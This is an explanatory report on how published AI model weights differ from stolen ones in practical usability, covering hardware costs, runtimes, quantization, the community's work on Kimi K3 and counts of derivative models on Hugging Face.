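# What public release of AI model weights adds that secret theft does not

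## Open release, public leak and secret theft

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. A language model uses them to compute its reply to a user's text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, so nobody can run the model without them. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

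Weights cost a great deal to produce and very little to copy. In a study of how AI companies could protect their weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that spending, and of the data collection and engineering behind it, for roughly the price of storage.

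"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Some also attach licences that restrict what people may do with the model, and the terms can differ within one company. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Alibaba released the version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion parameters (here, weights) under a standard open-source licence, and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that limit commercial use. Whether copyright covers weights at all is legally unsettled.

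### What else a working model needs

Model weights are a long list of numbers. To get output from them, a holder needs a description of the model's architecture, which shows how the numbers fit into layers and the order in which a computer applies them. The holder also needs the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments, or tokens, that the model learned to work with. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives scrambled input and returns nonsense. Running the model also requires a runtime, which is the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and hardware with enough memory to hold everything.

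A developer who publishes weights usually includes the architecture description and the tokenizer in the same download, while a thief may have to obtain them separately. RAND did not consider this much of an obstacle. It said a holder of stolen weights would still need only computing power and the architecture, and it judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because many employees have to know it, a single engineer can leak it from memory, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND did not count the tokenizer or the runtime, which a thief would also have to find, steal or write.

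Hardware is the heavier demand. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B. The model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory at its original sixteen bits per weight, or 405 gigabytes when quantized (stored with fewer bits) to eight bits, or one byte, per weight. An Nvidia H100, a standard processor for running such models, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. The quantized version needs at least eight H100s and the original needs eleven, or twelve to handle the longest inputs, which take another 123 gigabytes of working memory. The processors alone would therefore cost at least $200,000 to $300,000, not including a server to house them. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2,800 gigabytes and need thirty-five H100s, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally.

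RAND estimates that running a leading model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The estimate from Solaiman and colleagues is much higher because it covers owning the machines, while RAND's covers each use. Renting processors by the hour avoids the upfront cost, but a thief who rents has to put the stolen file on another company's computers, where someone might notice it.

### Fine-tuning and safeguards

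A person who holds the weights can change the model as well as run it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as legal documents or conversations in a language that the developer neglected. The result is a derivative, a model made from another model's weights. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues, four times as much as running it at sixteen bits. The best-known method that needs less memory is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, sometimes with a loss in performance.

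Developers use the same kind of further training to make a model decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so anyone who copies the file also copies its effects. The same is true of two other measures that Bengio and colleagues describe, which are leaving harmful material out of the training data and training a model in ways meant to make it resist harmful modification. Other safeguards run on the developer's own service, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of how customers use the model, and bans for those who misuse it. Anyone who runs the file on their own machines avoids these service safeguards from the start and can then try to train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues add that the developer can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install a corrected version.

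Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also override a closed model's safeguards when a developer lets customers fine-tune it on its servers, even if the customers don't intend it. But the developer can still see what is happening on its own servers and close the account.

### Three ways for weights to get out

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose. In a public leak, the weights reach the open internet without the owner's permission. In a secret theft, someone takes the weights without permission and keeps them to themselves or within a small group.

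| | Who holds a copy | Who knows of it | Who may lawfully work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone who cares to look | Anyone, within the terms of the licence |
| Public leak | Anyone who finds a copy | The public, including the owner | The owner and those it permits; doubtful for everyone else |
| Secret theft | The thief and a small circle | The thief; perhaps the owner and investigators | The owner and those it permits |

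Strangers can improve a model only if they know a copy exists and can get it, and most will want to publish their work under their own names. An open release allows all of this. After a leak, they know about the file and can find it, but publishing work on it may bring legal trouble. A secret thief can recruit outside help only by sharing the secret, and each helper makes discovery more likely.

A thief who posts stolen weights online turns the theft into a public leak. Nobody can reverse this, and RAND observes that guarding any particular copy of a model has no further value once the model is public. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, is separate from open release, public leak and secret theft. It can reproduce some of the existing model's ability without access to its weights.

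Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have come to light in the year since. The nearest case is an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence for or against secret theft, because a successful thief leaves the public nothing to confirm. Public leaks are better documented, and RAND counted one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked permanently by 2024.

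### Available and accessible

*Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, distinguishes having a model's weights from being able to use its capabilities. The paper calls a component of an AI system, such as its weights or training data, available when the developer has let people have it, and accessible when those people can use it in practice. It divides accessibility into three parts.

Resourcing covers whether people can pay for the hardware, storage and electricity, and for adapting the model if they need to. Technical usability covers the skill required and anything that reduces it, such as a chat window, an API (a connection through which other programs can send the model requests), software libraries or courses. It also includes licences and restrictions by age or country. Utility covers how useful the model is to someone once it runs, including whether it handles their language,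 whether it can read images or long documents, and whether its documentation is good enough to build on. Once a component is accessible, more people can use it, which can increase both the benefits and the number of malicious users.

The paper then compares two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, with two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone could download the weights of the first two, but people without the hardware to run them used them much as they used the closed models, as a service on someone else's computers. In this comparison, Meta did not sell API access to Llama, but other companies did, for about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude. These prices are long out of date, but they show that in early 2025 an ordinary user paid more to use Llama than Claude, even though Llama's weights were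 free to download.

*Beyond Release* is an inventory that does not measure how much use any single item adds. It was not written with thieves in mind, but its categories can be applied to them. Most of what falls under utility is in the file itself, since a stolen model handles the same languages and the same length of document as the original, though the thief may not get the documentation. Under resourcing, the thief has to find the hardware alone, while a downloader can look for a company that already runs the model. Technical usability is the hardest category to judge. Nobody builds a chat window for a model they have never heard of, but many runtimes and fine-tuning libraries work on whole families of models. Solaiman and colleagues list among the risks of such tools that malicious actors can use them as freely as anyone else.

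### Ecosystem amplification

A model's ecosystem is the people, software, hosts and documents that make its published weights easier to use and change. It includes inference providers, companies that run models on their own machines and sell access to them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Notion, which makes workplace software, paid one such provider, Fireworks, to run open-weight models inside its product. Notion's customers could use those models without holding the weights, owning the hardware to run them, or having any technical knowledge of them.

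Ecosystem amplification is the effective use that an ecosystem produces beyond what access to the weights alone would produce. Effective use means that an actor has the model running and doing the task in question, not just that they hold a copy. In an invented example, 10,000 people download a new model, and 200 of them have the machines and skill to make it do some task without help. Over the following months, other people compress the model, write guides to it and host it, and 3,000 people end up using it for the task, including some who never downloaded it. Access alone accounts for 200 of these users, and amplification accounts for the other 2,800.

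The figure of 200 is very hard to obtain outside an invented example. Runtimes, libraries and experienced hobbyists already exist when a new model arrives, so nobody observes what access alone would have achieved. Some of the help also predates the model. If half of the additional 2,800 users needed only a runtime that volunteers had written for earlier models, a thief could use that runtime too. A thief lacks the work that people did on this particular model: the compressed copies, the derivatives, the guides to its quirks and the hosting services. Total ecosystem amplification therefore overstates what release adds that theft does not, by the amount of help that a thief can also use.

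By some accounts, it makes little difference whether someone steals a model's weights or downloads them from a public release. RAND thought that abusing a model without restrictions or monitoring was "eminently feasible" for anyone who had the weights. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of published ones, possibly with none of the mitigations, and note that closed models are more capable on average. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues give reasons to expect a large difference. Much of the disagreement comes from which people each source considers. RAND was concerned with attackers up to and including states, which can supply their own engineers and data centres, while *Beyond Release* is about everyone else, most of whom cannot.

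What release adds beyond theft matters to whether a developer should publish a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as a common test for such decisions. It is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. People who argue that capable models will be stolen anyway are claiming that release adds little marginal risk, which is most plausible for the few actors able to carry out the theft. Their argument doesn't settle how many others would gain the capability from a release, or whether they would gain it from the weights themselves or from the help that others then provide for using them.

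How much users depend on help beyond the file itself also affects what anyone can do after release. If the file alone gives them most of what they need, only the decision to publish matters, because nobody can reverse it. If they depend heavily on help from websites and companies, those suppliers can still limit harmful use. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated one can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

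## Getting a model to run: software, compression and shared know-how

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights at midnight UTC on 27 July 2026, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). The weights came in 96 files totaling about 1.56 terabytes. Hardly any home computer has enough memory to run a model that size, and llama.cpp, the runtime that many hobbyists use, could not yet read the files. Over the next three days, volunteers and the startup Unsloth converted the files, wrote software for the new architecture and produced copies well under half the size. Smaller models go through the same steps with less trouble.

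### File formats and runtimes

Developers usually publish weights as safetensors files, which hold labelled blocks of numbers, and put the architecture description and tokenizer in separate files. Server software reads these directly. People who run models on their own machines mostly use GGUF, a format that packs the weights together with the tokenizer and the settings a runtime needs. Conversion requires no training and need not change any weight. A volunteer, hudabey, converted Kimi K3 on 29 July by rearranging the numbers, then confirmed that random samples matched Moonshot's release bit for bit (*Kimi K3 GGUF*).

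The runtime also has to support the model's architecture. K3 combines several unusual types of layer, so programmers had to write and test code for each. Moonshot prepared for this with the makers of vLLM, a runtime for servers that handle many users at once. vLLM (2026) previewed its K3 support five days before the release. It also described a long collaboration in which Moonshot used vLLM in its own operations and vLLM supported several earlier Kimi models from the day they were released. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced working support on 27 July.

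Llama.cpp, which runs on personal computers as well as servers, took longer. An outside contributor, gabriellarson, had written the code for the earlier Kimi K2 in *Model : Add support for Kimi-K2*. For K3, llama.cpp member pwilkin wrote the code in an experimental branch, and Unsloth added image input in a modified copy. hudabey noted that the main version still could not run K3 on 29 July, so users had to find one of the unofficial versions and compile it themselves. The main version seems to have caught up later, since 0dev's *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3* describes a release that extends its K3 support.

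A runtime that does the arithmetic correctly can still produce nonsense if it formats the conversation wrongly. Because a language model continues a text, the runtime has to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, using exactly the markers that the model saw in training. Most developers supply a template for this, but Moonshot supplied a program that llama.cpp could not use. A volunteer known as Xenova wrote an equivalent template. Another volunteer, GrEarl, adapted it for llama.cpp in *Kimi K3 GGUF* and checked it against Moonshot's program on 28 test conversations, all of which matched exactly. The experimental branch also lacked code for reading K3's output, so users could get empty replies until somebody else wrote a fix.

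### Who maintains llama.cpp

Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied who does this work. They collected 7,681 pull requests (proposed code changes) that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, sorted them by the part of the program affected, and traced the contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles.

By the end of that period llama.cpp supported 104 model families, and the companies behind the models had done little of the work. Among the 69 families with at least five accepted changes, the median number of changes from the model's own developer was zero. Model developers made 6.7% of the changes overall, the project's core team 34.4%, and people whose employer the researchers could not identify 30.2%. Some of the unidentified people may have worked for model developers, so 6.7% is probably a low estimate,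 but even if all of them did, outsiders would still have made most of the changes.

Supporting a model family in llama.cpp took a median of only five accepted changes, compared with forty for each type of hardware. The work is mostly short, but it depends on someone choosing to do it soon after a model's release. Independent volunteers are less and less likely to be the ones who do it. Individuals made about 65% of all accepted changes in the project's first quarters and about 30% by 2026, as its core team and companies took over more of the work.

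Moonshot's work with vLLM suggests that developers neglect llama.cpp in particular and take more care over the software that businesses run on servers. Some developers do serve home users. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) reports that Tencent published official GGUF copies of its 299-billion-parameter model Hy3 within eleven days of release. That seems unusual. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of a Hugging Face report, states that Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models.

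### How much memory a model needs

Once the software works, the main obstacle is memory. The weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, which requires a data-centre processor or several consumer ones. At 4 bits, it needs 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, such as K3, needs 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Conversations require additional working memory.

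The 5.6-terabyte figure for K3 is hypothetical because Moonshot never released a 16-bit version. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company used quantization-aware training, in which the developer rounds the weights during the later stages of training so that the model learns to work with rounded numbers. The published files are somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes because every 32 of the 4-bit weights share an 8-bit scaling number, which brings the total for those 2.72 trillion or so weights to 1.45 terabytes. Moonshot also left the remaining 60 billion or so weights at 16 bits, which adds about 0.12 terabytes.

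K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its weights sit in separate groups (experts) and the model uses only a few of them at a time. Each token passes through 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, since the next token may use any of the other experts. Using so few experts at a time also makes it practical to keep most of them in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower and much cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor.

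### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, and stores one scale per block of weights for turning the whole numbers back into approximate weights. With 4 bits there are sixteen possible values, and a simple scheme uses the fifteen from −7 to 7. For a block of weights *w*:

- scale: *s* = (largest absolute value of *w* in the block) ÷ 7
- stored number: *q* = *w* ÷ *s*, rounded to the nearest whole number
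- restored weight: *s* × *q*
- error: *w* − *s* × *q*

Take a block of four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.06. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Divided by the scale | 7.0 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Stored | 7 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Restored | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error | 0 | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

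The scale also takes up space. A 16-bit scale for every four weights would add 4 bits to each weight and undo a third of the saving, so real formats share each scale among more weights. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit to each, making a 27-billion-parameter model about 15 gigabytes instead of 13.5.

The drawback of large blocks is that one unusually large weight can make the others round to zero. If the first weight in the example were 7.00 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1.00 and the other three weights would all become zero.

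Errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. With 2 bits, the same scheme can use only −1, 0 and 1. A scale of 0.70 preserves the first weight and turns the other three into zeros, for a total squared error of 0.126. A scale of 0.50 restores the block as 0.50, −0.50, 0 and 0, which gets the largest weight wrong but lowers the total squared error to 0.096. Much of the skill in quantization lies in choices like this. When GrEarl compressed K3 to about 2 bits, trying six candidate scales for each small group of weights reduced the typical error from 33% of the weights' typical size to 28%, without changing the file size.

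Others go further by running sample text through the model to measure which weights most influence its output, then storing those weights more precisely. Unsloth also gives more bits to some parts of the model than to others.

### What compression costs in quality

Compressing a model to 4 bits reduces its performance only slightly. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* reports that a 4-bit version of the 2025 model Kimi K2 scored 94.84 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 94.92 for the original. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test could hide a larger loss on harder work. The original version of K3 is already 4-bit, so it has no such loss.

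Below 4 bits the loss becomes easy to measure. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports how often the company's compressed copies and the full model rank the same token as the most likely to come next. It also compares their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing human-written text. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

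| Copy of Kimi K3 | Size in gigabytes | Same top token as the full model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,560 | (reference) | 1.46 |
| 2-bit, larger | 861 | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 2-bit, smaller | 711 | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 1-bit, larger | 649 | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 1-bit, smaller | 594 | 78.9% | 2.58 |

Unsloth calls the agreement rate "accuracy", but it isn't a test score. The smallest copy would prefer a different next token from the full model about one time in five. That token may be a harmless synonym or a wrong digit in a calculation, so the rate doesn't show how many tasks the copy would still complete.

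These are Unsloth's measurements of its own product, but a rival has checked one of them. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, qtum tested several copies on one machine with the same text and found that Unsloth's smallest raised perplexity from 1.35 to 1.88. These numbers differ from Unsloth's because the test conditions were different. qtum's own 1-bit copy, at 579 gigabytes, scored 1.92, but the test was too short for a difference that small to be meaningful.

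qtum then deleted 64 of the 896 experts in each layer. K3 uses its experts very unevenly, and in one layer the busiest had handled 57,948 tokens of sample text while the least busy had handled 52. Removing the least important experts brought the file down to 540 gigabytes, and perplexity rose only to 1.96, again within the margin of error. But the test used a few thousand tokens of Wikipedia text. An expert that is idle on Wikipedia might matter for a specialised task, and a short test on general prose would be unlikely to reveal it.

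File size is a poor guide to quality. Unsloth tested another group's 619-gigabyte copy, which was larger than Unsloth's own smallest, and measured a perplexity of 54.6. qtum tried compressing K3 to 1.125 bits per weight, using a format that keeps only the sign of each weight and one scale for every 128 weights. Perplexity rose to about 500,000, which makes the model useless. Yet Prism ML's Bonsai-27B also uses 1.125 bits per weight, and Hugging Face reports that it takes up 3.9 gigabytes instead of 54, keeps about 90% of its 16-bit benchmark scores and runs at 44 tokens per second on a laptop. According to qtum, the format failed on K3 because such formats suit models trained at very few bits from the start.

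### Registries and Hugging Face

A registry is a site that stores models, describes them and lets other software fetch them by name. The largest is the Hugging Face Hub, which had 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, according to The AI Wire. Compressed copies there can be downloaded more often than the originals. Over 30 days in the summer of 2026, users downloaded the official compressed version of Ornith, a coding model with 35 billion parameters, 1.79 million times in the GGUF format and the original 1.14 million times, by Hugging Face's count. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, which publishes unofficial copies, third among the sources of derivatives on the Hub, behind Qwen and Google.

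Listing a model doesn't ensure that it runs. GrEarl's page for K3 included Hugging Face's standard commands for more than a dozen programs, including the ordinary version of llama.cpp, but further down GrEarl warned that this version did not support K3.

In their study of llama.cpp, Lee and colleagues argue that Hugging Face has become hard to avoid even for people who run models at home. Users find models on its Hub, and llama.cpp can download them from there with a single command. The script that converts models to GGUF expects Hugging Face's file layout. Both the script and the download feature came from Hugging Face. In February 2026 the company hired llama.cpp's founder, Georgi Gerganov, and his core team. An earlier investment had paid for their work for a while but had not given the project permanent funding.

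The researchers describe Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point", a point everyone else has to go through. Their evidence better supports the claim that it is the easiest route than the claim that it is the only one. Anyone is still free to copy and change llama.cpp's code, and a GGUF file runs from any disk without an account or an internet connection. Llama.cpp would load a stolen model just as easily if it supported the model's architecture.

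### Help from other users

Many people still get stuck even with software and compressed files. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group the posts by topic, and closely read a sample of the most discussed posts (the paper gives the sample size as both 134 and 124).

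Members ask one another for versions of a model in other sizes, for evidence that a compressed copy still works well, and for fixes when a new version of a runtime stops loading old files. Others often respond with work as well as advice. One member released a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, but lacked the means to train larger versions. Others then donated computing power, trained it at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared compressed copies. When someone tested how much quality a model lost at different levels of quantization, others added results for 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. Members frustrated by constant format changes pushed for GGUF as a common standard, and one built KoboldCpp, a more stable variant of llama.cpp.

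Forum members still found the process hard. They complained of scattered code and complicated installation, and one called it "a usability nightmare". Costs varied widely with the task. One member processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosting company. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to cost less than paying OpenAI.

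The sample is a poor guide to how often people need help or how often that help works. Lee and colleagues chose the posts with the most comments and left out those about operating-system trouble and particular consumer hardware, where much of the basic installation help would be. They also did not follow up to see who got a model running. The study does show that strangers do substantial technical work on one another's models.

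### Kimi K3's first days and its hardware needs

The first compressed copies of K3 appeared almost at once. GrEarl's first upload could not have run on any machine because its labels were too long for llama.cpp, essential settings were missing, one number was in the wrong format, and image-processing weights were mixed in with the text weights. GrEarl uploaded a corrected 2-bit version of 929 gigabytes on 28 July, the day after K3's release. GrEarl did not have the hardware to run it, but another user loaded it the same day on an Amazon cloud machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors, got coherent answers, and reported the remaining faults. Unsloth released its copies on 29 July, according to *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a guide on a personal blog.

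The computing was cheap, with GrEarl's last round of compression taking 38.5 minutes and about $8 of processor time. The hard part was working out exactly what llama.cpp required, and for that GrEarl relied on pwilkin's public code and a stranger with a bigger computer. A thief could also pay for the processor time, but could not post the file for strangers to test.

Compression shrinks K3 less than it shrank earlier models. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes shrinking K2 from 1.09 terabytes to 245 gigabytes, or by about 78%. K2 came with about 8 bits per weight, while K3 comes with about 4, so Unsloth's smallest copy of K3 saves only 62% and is still more than twice the size of the 245-gigabyte K2.

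Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators (processors built for AI), according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. At $25,000 each, the early-2025 price of an H100, 64 accelerators would cost $1.6 million. Northflank (2026) notes that the recommendation is for companies serving many users and that Moonshot has not published a minimum. Twenty H100s have enough memory to hold the published weights. The smallest of Unsloth's copies needs about 610 gigabytes of memory in total, which Unsloth says a high-end Apple desktop linked to a second machine can provide.

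Such a setup can be very slow. On a server with eight H100s and two terabytes of ordinary memory, qtum ran the 579-gigabyte copy at 3 tokens per second for reading input and 6.8 for producing output. At those rates, K3 would take nearly an hour to read a 10,000-token document and another 25 minutes to write 10,000 tokens. K3 always reasons at length before it answers, so outputs of that length are quite possible. On the eight newer B200s, GrEarl's 2-bit copy read input at up to 330 tokens per second and produced about 17.5 tokens per second.

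Few people seem to have tried. GrEarl's copy had 1,182 downloads in a month and hudabey's had 174, though Unsloth's may have had many more. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all Hub downloads to date, according to The AI Wire, partly because small models have been there for longer. Quantization can let someone run a 27-billion-parameter model on a computer they already own instead of a data-centre processor. With K3, it only reduces the cost from that of a small data centre to that of one very expensive server, and anyone without such a server has to use a hosting company's machines.

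## How many derivative models appear, and how fast

Derivatives include compressed copies, like those of Kimi K3 that volunteers posted in its first days, as well as fine-tuned versions, merges and copies with the refusals removed. Most information about how many exist comes from the Hugging Face Hub, because most people post them there and anyone can look up the basic details of every public model. Researchers rely mainly on the parent model that an uploader names and the number of times people download each model.

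### The base-model tag

Someone who uploads a model to the Hub can name the model it came from, which the site records as a tag such as "base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-8B". The tag can also show whether the new model is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, an adapter or a merge. Low-rank adaptation produces an adapter, which users load alongside the original weights. A merge combines the weights of two or more models.

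A count of these tags misses every derivative whose uploader left the field blank. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid annotators to look up the origins of the Hub's most popular models because the site's records often lack them. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, searched for fine-tunes by name as well as by tag and still expected to have missed some. No public count covers the models that companies fine-tune and keep on their own servers. Counts from the Hub also leave out models posted only on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

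Tags can also make the total too high, since many tagged models are near-duplicates, spam or abandoned experiments. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) try to remove these by counting a derivative only if it names one of about 1,500 of the best-known open language models as its parent and has had more than five downloads. They also exclude copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers. Some spam still got through and caused a false peak in June 2024.

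These rules make sense for finding out which models people choose to build on, but they are less suitable for measuring ecosystem amplification. This is because a GGUF copy often lets someone run a model at home, while a fine-tune with six downloads has probably helped hardly anyone.

### Four totals for Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen family has more derivatives than any other, but the reported total varies almost threefold depending on who is counting and how. In a spring review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) gave one figure for derivatives and a much larger one for all models with a Qwen tag. Two months earlier, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* had given the larger number as the count of derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a new count that Hugging Face published on 14 August. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that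 Alibaba sent journalists a figure about twice as high.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March | over 113,000 | Qwen derivatives on the Hub |
| March | over 200,000 | All models on the Hub with a Qwen tag |
| August | 151,448 | Qwen derivatives on the Hub |
| August | over 300,000 | Qwen derivatives by Alibaba's own count |

The two March figures differ by about 87,000 models. The Hub also tags models by architecture, so a Qwen tag can appear on a fine-tune of Qwen that names no parent, or on a model trained from scratch using Qwen's design. The true number of Qwen derivatives on the Hub in March was therefore probably between the two figures.

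Alibaba's figure is harder to assess because the company doesn't seem to have explained it. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, repeats the 300,000 figure and describes 151,448 as the number on Hugging Face alone, so the other half would be on ModelScope and elsewhere. That is possible, but a loose definition of "derivative" could also explain much of the difference. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* found a similar gap in downloads, where Alibaba claimed over 3 billion and Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion, though Qwen ranks first by either count.

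Even the August figure mixes different kinds of work. The 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, which Lambert and Brand would leave out, would make up nearly a fifth of it if Hugging Face included them all.

Counts also depend on whether researchers include derivatives of derivatives. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may list that copy as the parent, and the new model then counts towards Qwen's total only if the researchers trace it back to the original.

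### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these chains across the whole Hub in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and linked each to any parent listed in its record. A base model, its derivatives, their derivatives and so on form a family tree.

One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. People had made only eighteen of these directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. The other 128 all descended from two of the five fine-tunes. Someone who counted only the models listed as direct derivatives of IBM's original would therefore have found eighteen instead of 146. The deepest family trees ran to nearly forty generations.

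Laufer and colleagues report that quantized copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have other models derived from them. People usually quantize a model to run it, and anyone who wants to train it further has reason to start from a version with more precise weights.

The trees miss some links between models. If an uploader didn't name a parent, the model starts its own tree. Each size of a model that a developer releases separately also starts its own tree, so the versions of Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters count as unrelated. The dates for older models are also unreliable, because Hugging Face began recording them in March 2022 and gave everything already on the site the same date.

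Laufer and colleagues also found that the description uploaded with a derivative model was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had a description stating that software had generated the text. Most derivatives therefore seem to add little documentation of their own.

### Downloads

The number of derivatives doesn't show whether anyone uses them. Downloads are a better guide, though Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls them "a very noisy metric". The Hub counts almost any request for a model's files as a download, so a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the same model every hour adds 720 a month.

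Download counts can be very noisy. Users and their programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meanings of texts, 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads for the whole Hugging Face Hub between June 2020 and August 2025. Part of the difference is growth, but Longpre and colleagues also had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day.

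Their study is the most careful of those that use downloads. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. Old models get a lot of automated traffic. For example, vLLM's developers use OPT-125M, a small 2022 model, to test their software.

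Longpre and colleagues found that, with both filters in place, accounts that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, posts ready-to-run copies for the desktop program LM Studio. It received 16.4% of downloads, more than the DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) accounts combined. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

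These figures are good evidence that the ecosystem matters, because so many users chose a version that someone else had prepared even though the developer's own files were on the same site. They don't show how many of those users would have managed without the ecosystem.

### A few models get most of the use

In the study by Longpre and colleagues, 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the Hugging Face Hub, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring review attributes the same percentage to the 200 most downloaded models, which looks like a mistake. All four of the review's writers also worked on the study. The researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave only 2,875 different models because many stayed on the list for a long time. Downloads are still very concentrated, but less so than the review suggests.

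Bhandari and colleagues found that downloads were much more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models receiving 80% of them. They used the Hub's public totals, which include repeated requests from the same user. Automated traffic to a few old models probably explains much of the difference.

The spring review reports that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads, while The AI Wire gives 85.6% for August 2026. New uploads can't explain the difference. Longpre and colleagues found about 1.03 million models below the threshold in August 2025, and the Hub gained about 1.08 million models over the following year. Even if none of the new models had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen to only about 71%. Either the two figures come from different methods or one of them is wrong. Both imply that well over a million models have had very little use.

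Fine-tuning is also concentrated in a few base models. Bhandari and colleagues tracked 4,121 base models and found that 52 of them accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. An average number of derivatives per release would therefore be misleading, since a typical release gets far fewer and a handful get thousands.

### How fast derivatives appear

People added between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives a day to the Hub during the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Hugging Face takes the steady rate as a sign that people build on Qwen routinely, not only when a new version comes out. But Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so the average one gains fewer than one derivative every two days.

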